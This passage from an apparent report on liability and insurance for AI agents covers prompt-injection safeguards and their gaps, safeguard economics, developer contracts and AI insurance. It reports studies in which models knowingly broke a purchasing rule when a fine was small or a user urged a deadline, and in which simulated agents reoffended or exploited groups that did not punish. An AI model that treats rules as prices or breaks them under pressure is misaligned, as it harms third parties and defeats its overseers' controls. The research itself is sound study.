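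The guarantee also depends on the software having no security holes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's defenses, found by building an agent on a formally verified interpreter. Agents that click on a screen are harder to protect, because a program can recognize an instruction to send an email but can't tell from a click's coordinates what the click will do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the two-model design to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones. Their version guarantees which steps the agent can take, but not that the data guiding those steps is true.

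These systems mostly protect against attackers, whereas the referral agent makes an honest mistake. Labels would catch that mistake if the program built the list of permitted readers from the clinic's registration number in the doctor's letter. The program would then block the clinic with the similar name, much as the $2 filter does. If it built the list from the agent's own choice in the directory, the labels would miss the mistake.

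As Kim and colleagues configured it, Flowsh also had an exception that let an agent send confidential data anywhere if no untrusted text had influenced it, on the assumption that the user wanted the data sent. The referral agent could confuse the two clinics while reading only trusted text, and the exception would then let it send the record to the wrong one. An operator can switch the exception off but would then have to handle more requests for approval.

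Labels and rules, like an agent's other permissions, are written settings that a court can examine. The court could ask why the hospital left the exception on, or why it listed every clinic in the directory as a permitted reader.

### The loss at which a safeguard pays for itself

The figures for Flowsh are complete enough to work out when a strictly liable operator would adopt Flowsh. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a completed task is worth $5 and an approval takes $1 of staff time. Suppose also that a million tokens cost $5. The alternative is to run the agent without restrictions or approvals.

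| Cost per task | Flowsh with approvals | Flowsh without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks no longer completed | $0.29 | $1.76 |
| Approvals | $1.20 | $0 |
| Extra tokens | $0.29 | $0.19 |
| Total | $1.78 | $1.95 |

With approvals, for example, the agent completes 88.2% of tasks instead of 94.1%, which loses about 29 cents a task if each task is worth $5. It also uses 141,000 tokens a task instead of 83,000. The extra time, about 13 seconds, costs nothing if nobody is waiting. Without Flowsh, asking a person to approve every risky action would take 6.7 approvals a task. At $1 each, that comes to $6.70, which is more than the task is worth.

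Let *q* be the chance that a task meets an attack that would succeed against the unrestricted agent, *s* the share of those attacks that the safeguard stops, and *L* the loss from each attack. The safeguard saves the operator *s* × *q* × *L* in expected damages per task, so the operator adopts it if *L* exceeds the safeguard's cost per task divided by *s* × *q*.

| Safeguard | Smallest loss that justifies it, 1 attack in 1,000 tasks | Smallest loss that justifies it, 1 attack in 10,000 tasks |
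|---|---|---|
| Flowsh, reviewers stop every attack | $1,780 | $17,800 |
| Flowsh, reviewers stop half | $3,560 | $35,600 |
| Flowsh, blocks without asking | $1,950 | $19,500 |

If a leaked record costs $10,000, the operator adopts Flowsh with perfect reviewers once successful attacks would hit more than about one task in 5,600. If the operator owed only California's maximum of $799 for one person's data, it would not adopt any version at either rate.

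When tasks are worth $5 and reviewers miss half the attacks, the operator does better to block an action than to ask a reviewer about it, provided the safeguard is worth having. But when tasks are worth $20, Flowsh costs $2.67 with approvals and $7.25 without them, so even a mediocre reviewer may be worth paying.

The least certain number in the calculation is *q*, because the tests measure only what happens once an attack reaches the model, and nobody has published how often attacks reach a hospital's agent. Real models also resist many attacks that the worst-case test counts as successes. If the model alone would resist nine attacks in ten, it would take ten times as many attempts to reach the same *q*. An operator could estimate *q* by keeping records of blocked actions, and a strictly liable operator would save money by doing so.

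The result also depends on victims being able to trace the leak. If only one in four could, the losses in the table would have to be four times as large for the operator to adopt Flowsh. At one attack in 1,000 tasks, the threshold would be $7,120 with perfect reviewers and $14,240 with reviewers who stop half the attacks. The operator would therefore adopt Flowsh to prevent a $10,000 leak in the first case but not in the second.

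### Telling agents about penalties

An operator might hope to avoid paying for a safeguard by telling the agent what a violation would cost. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested a similar idea by having twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and choose a supplier of printer toner. The prompt told the assistant to watch costs and included a state environmental rule on purchases of more than $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Some prompts mentioned no penalty, while others mentioned a fine, ranging from $2,400 with an unlikely audit to $7,200 with a likely one.

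The small fine often reduced compliance. When the prompt worded the rule as a command, seven of the twelve models obeyed it less often if told of the small fine, and the other five always obeyed with or without it. When the prompt only stated that a regulation covered such purchases, the small fine lowered compliance in half the models. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

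| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

A large fine sometimes restored compliance. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, returned to 100% when the prompt worded the rule as a command. News that another company had paid a fine also raised compliance, from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Okamoto and colleagues compare the small fine to one in a well-known study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Each figure rests on at most 25 trials, so differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Most of the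 models are open-weight models that companies might adapt for their own use, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

A model that treats a fine as a price behaves like the calculating injurer in the economic theory. Complying cost $2,400 more, and an unlikely $2,400 fine costs less than that on average. Under strict liability, this attitude causes no problem if the price equals the harm. But if victims could trace only one leak in four, an agent that knew its operator's expected damages would count only a quarter of the harm. An operator that wants its agent to weigh consequences should therefore tell it the cost to the victim. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts out of the prompt for the models that reacted worst to small fines.

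Pressure from users reduced compliance more than any fine did. With the neutral wording and the small fine, an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100%. In 96% of more than 6,700 violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it then broke. Under an intent-based rule, a record of this reasoning could be a claimant's best evidence if a court attributed the agent's knowledge to the company.

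Punishing the agent itself has worked poorly so far. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending because its profile instructed it to create conflict. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could join a group that punished freeloaders or one that did not. Agents built on reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while agents running GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

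*Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime fell as the described punishment became more severe, but its agents were playing people in different countries and may only have reproduced what the model had learned about human behavior. None of these experiments dealt with leaks or compared strict liability with negligence, so they cannot show whether an agent would act differently if it knew which rule applied to its operator.

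## Insurance and contract terms

The law determines whom a patient can sue, but who ends up paying often depends on contracts and insurance. A developer's contract can pass a loss on to the hospital that uses its model, and the hospital's insurance may not cover harm caused by AI.

### What developers' contracts provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", and the customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first.

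Each side also gives the other an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost when a third party sues. Anthropic's covers only claims that the service infringes intellectual property. The customer's covers claims related to data the customer supplied and claims related to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. The twelve-month limit does not apply to either indemnity.

OpenAI, which also sells finished agents, has similar terms. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share". Customers must give clear instructions, set limits and review what the agents do. OpenAI indemnifies customers for outputs that infringe intellectual property, but not for anything that goes wrong with a beta product.

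In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI limited each side's liability to twelve months' payments. It also required customers to indemnify it, without limit, against any claim related to an application they had built on its models. The January 2026 version still exempts indemnities and gross negligence from the limit, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) from ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. For merchants who send it product listings, OpenAI limits its total liability to $1,000.

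### Where a $1 million loss ends up

Suppose the hospital built its referral agent on a developer's model and handles 60,000 referrals a year. Each referral uses 83,000 tokens at $5 per million, so the hospital pays the developer about $25,000 a year. After a change to the model, the agent sends 100 records to the wrong clinics before anyone notices. The errors cost the patients $10,000 each.

The patients never signed the contract, so its limits do not bind them. If the law allows it, they can sue the hospital, the developer or both. The contract then determines how the hospital and the developer divide the $1 million.

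| What happens | Developer pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sue the hospital, which claims against the developer | $0 to $25,000 | $975,000 to $1 million |
| Patients sue the developer, and the hospital's indemnity applies | $0 | $1 million |
| The same, but the hospital can pay only $300,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Patients sue the developer, and the indemnity does not apply | $975,000 to $1 million | $0 to $25,000 |

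In the first case, the hospital might recover nothing, because the developer never promised accurate outputs and a court might treat the payments to patients as an indirect loss. OpenAI's 2025 indemnity would clearly cover the second case, since the referral agent is an application the hospital built. Anthropic's probably would too, because the claims relate to records the hospital supplied. But Anthropic loses its indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from its own breach of contract or violation of law. Strict liability does not require a violation, so a developer could be strictly liable to patients and still collect the full amount from the hospital.

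A law that makes developers strictly liable would therefore cost them most when their customers cannot pay. Developers would have a reason to check their customers' finances or require them to buy insurance, but less reason to reduce errors in the model. Bargaining, as discussed earlier, could restore some of that incentive because hospitals would pay more for a safer model if they knew how often each one failed, but few have this information.

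In its case for the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers push liability onto small companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The criticism applies well to the change that misdirected the 100 records, but less well to a hospital that gave its agent access to every psychiatric file, because only the hospital controls that access. Neither company's terms divide losses mainly by who could have prevented them.

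The ARCH Act would void any clause that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act, even if the parties signed it after the harm. It would also override contract terms that limit liability or require arbitration. But the Act covers only catastrophes, so the hospital would still owe the whole $1 million in the second case.

If a court read it literally, the Future of Life Institute's draft would also void a frontier AI developer's own liability insurance, because an insurer is "a person other than a frontier AI developer" that contracts to indemnify one. This effect is apparently unintended. The clause was meant for contracts between developers and their customers, and a state that adopts the Act could exempt insurers.

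The AI LEAD Act's limits on contract terms would apply to smaller losses. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, they would also stop developers from restricting where a deployer can bring a claim. Anthropic and OpenAI require arbitration, so they would probably have to change their contracts.

### AI exclusions in general policies

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable. Under negligence, a hospital that took due care owes its patients nothing for leaks that still happen, so the patients bear those losses however much insurance the hospital has. Under strict liability, the hospital's insurer would pay if the policy covers AI.

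Many American businesses buy general liability insurance on standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, a unit of Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

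The exclusions are broad. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for personal and advertising injury, removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition, which includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model fits that definition even when it causes harm by sending a file rather than by writing something.

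The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further by excluding any use or development of AI from its policies for directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. In July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption. She thought some insurers would charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it, since customers might reject policies with such large gaps.

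Many general policies already exclude leaks of personal data, so the hospital would probably turn to its cyber insurance. The law firm Fenwick notes that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and that policies for technology companies could cover software errors. Insurers call this "silent" coverage because the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Its lead author works for an AI insurer, which gains if companies think their existing policies are inadequate.

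An insurance exclusion can make a solvent company more careful. A strictly liable hospital that has to pay for its own leaks will install the $2 filter, while one with silent coverage at an unchanged premium may not. But if a small vendor loses its coverage, the patients it harms may have nobody to collect from, and the vendor has little incentive to be careful because it has few assets to lose.

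### Insurance for AI agents

Some insurers now sell AI-specific cover. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million per organization for liability arising from AI, including autonomous agents, backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a package that adds $10 million of cyber cover from the insurer Chaucer. Rules agreed in advance determine which policy pays, which would help when a record is sent to the wrong person, since that is both a data breach and an AI error.

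A $25 million limit would cover 2,500 leaked records at $10,000 each. That is enough for a hospital that expects twelve leaks a year, but not for one that loses its whole database. The sellers advertise their limits but not their prices, so outsiders cannot tell how much less a company with good safeguards pays.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions and finds that insurers specialize. For example, the reinsurer Munich Re has since 2018 covered models whose performance declines over time, while Armilla emphasizes false outputs and general AI liability. The comparison relies mostly on insurers' public statements, and Leung and colleagues warn that an insurer might not pay a claim that its marketing appears to cover.

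The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, audits AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells liability cover to the agents' vendors and the vendors' customers. Reinsurance News reports that the audit results determine the price of cover and whether AIUC offers it at all. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make a company take particular safety measures before certification.

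Trout and colleagues argue that insurers judge safety better than ordinary auditors, because they lose money when they approve a dangerous system. This reasoning applies to AIUC to the extent it bears the losses itself. A company that writes the standard, runs the audit and sells the policy also earns more if more agents pass.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

Shavell showed that compulsory insurance restores the incentive to take care only if the insurer can observe the safeguards. Otherwise it creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for the harm.

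A deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays itself, can encourage precautions even if the insurer can't see whether the customer takes them. The hospital would install the filter if its deductible were above $2,500 a leak, the same sum that a strictly liable company needs to have at stake. A small vendor may not be able to afford a deductible that size.

An audit lets the insurer charge for the actual risk. Without one, the insurer has to assume there is no filter and charge $10 a referral. With an audit, the hospital can prove that it has the filter and pay a premium of $2, plus $2 for the filter. That saves $6 a referral, so an audit that costs $60,000 a year pays for itself above 10,000 referrals. At 60,000 referrals, the hospital saves $300,000 a year after paying for the audit. A clinic with 3,000 referrals would lose money on the audit, and without one the filter wouldn't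 lower its premium, so it would have no financial reason to install the filter.

An insurance premium, like a developer's price, discourages overuse only if it rises with each referral. Trout and colleagues suggest that model developers could give insurers data on how much each customer uses an agent.

An audit can also go out of date. Trout and colleagues think yearly questionnaires are too slow for AI, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. They recommend repeated tests, including simulated attacks. A company can use a passed audit as evidence of due care under negligence, but under strict liability the audit helps the company only by lowering its premiums and preventing leaks.

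Some historical evidence suggests that insurers reduce harm. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a condition of getting insurance. Trout and colleagues also point to American workplaces, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers buy insurance for injured workers. That system is close to strict liability, because workers do not have to prove carelessness. But machines and safety practices were improving anyway, so it is unclear how much of the decline insurance caused. The studies of Texas oil producers and American drivers found opposite effects.

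Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits, and conclude that governments will have to require companies to disclose serious incidents.

### One model, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because an insurer with many customers can then predict its total claims. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could cause losses at thousands of insured companies at once.

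Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will see more than 20 less than once every 500 years on average. If all the hospitals use the same model and only a flaw in that model causes losses, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 claim together. The table assumes that investors want an 8% annual return on the money they set aside beyond expected claims.

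| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per hospital | $10,800 | $89,200 |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is about eight times as high. Few hospitals would pay $89,200 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said insurers can absorb a very large loss at one customer but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". They consider correlated risk the only new problem that AI poses for insurance, since insurers have long dealt with intentional wrongdoing and poor security.

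The danger is smaller because developers offer several kinds of model that fail in different ways, and because most companies that build applications keep a second developer's model in reserve. A reserve model helps when the main one stops working, but not when the main one keeps running and confuses more addresses than before, because nobody knows to switch.

A change in the law can cause correlated losses. If a court ruling made all deployers strictly liable for leaks, every insurer's claims would rise at once, under policies the insurers had priced for negligence. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. A statute that applied only to future harm would give insurers time to change their prices.

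For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by an outside model's failure. With that exclusion, the hospital whose agent misdirected 100 records could recover nothing from its insurer and at most $25,000 from the developer. To rely on the exclusion, the insurer would have to prove that the model was at fault and not the hospital's settings, which requires good logs.

### The Price-Anderson Act

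Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Electric utilities would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers could not cover the largest accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now divides the cost of an accident among three parties.

- The operator buys private insurance of $500 million for each site.
- If that runs out, every reactor owner in the country pays up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With some 95 reactors, this raises about $15 billion.
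- The law caps liability at roughly the sum of these amounts. Beyond it, Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not committed any money.

The government originally provided $500 million of cover, and private insurers provided $60 million. The industry pool had replaced the government's cover by the early 1980s, once there were enough reactors to share the cost. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and no accident has yet drawn on the pool.

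The Act also simplifies claims. The operator's insurance covers anyone legally responsible, including the reactor's manufacturer, so victims do not have to work out who made the mistake. In the most serious accidents, operators must give up many usual defenses, which makes their liability nearly strict.

The pool gives reactor operators a reason to watch one another, since each pays for the others' accidents. The industry set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island. But the pool does little to make the operator at fault more careful. Once its own $500 million of insurance has run out, the owner of a single reactor pays about one cent of each further dollar of harm, the same as any other owner of one reactor. Federal regulation makes up for this, with government inspectors stationed at every plant.

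Trout and colleagues propose something similar for AI disasters, including a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers and a government backstop. They expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also discusses combining lawsuits, legal protection for companies that adopt safeguards, and compensation without proof of fault.

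The nuclear industry's insurance pool is an imperfect model for AI developers. Three large developers would each have to promise about $5 billion to match it. Each would pay a third of any further loss, instead of a hundredth as in the nuclear pool, so it would have more reason to be careful. But a method of attack that worked on all their models could cause losses for every member at once, leaving the pool weakest when its members needed it. AI developers also have no equivalent of the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, so capping their liability would remove an incentive for care that no regulator is in a position to replace.

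The Act also places the cost on the company that runs the reactor, not on its builder. Developers could cite this as a precedent for making hospitals indemnify them. But a nuclear operator is a licensed company with one dangerous business and engineers who understand it, whereas a hospital cannot inspect the model it rents. OpenAI both built and ran the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would have paid whether liability fell on the builder or the operator.
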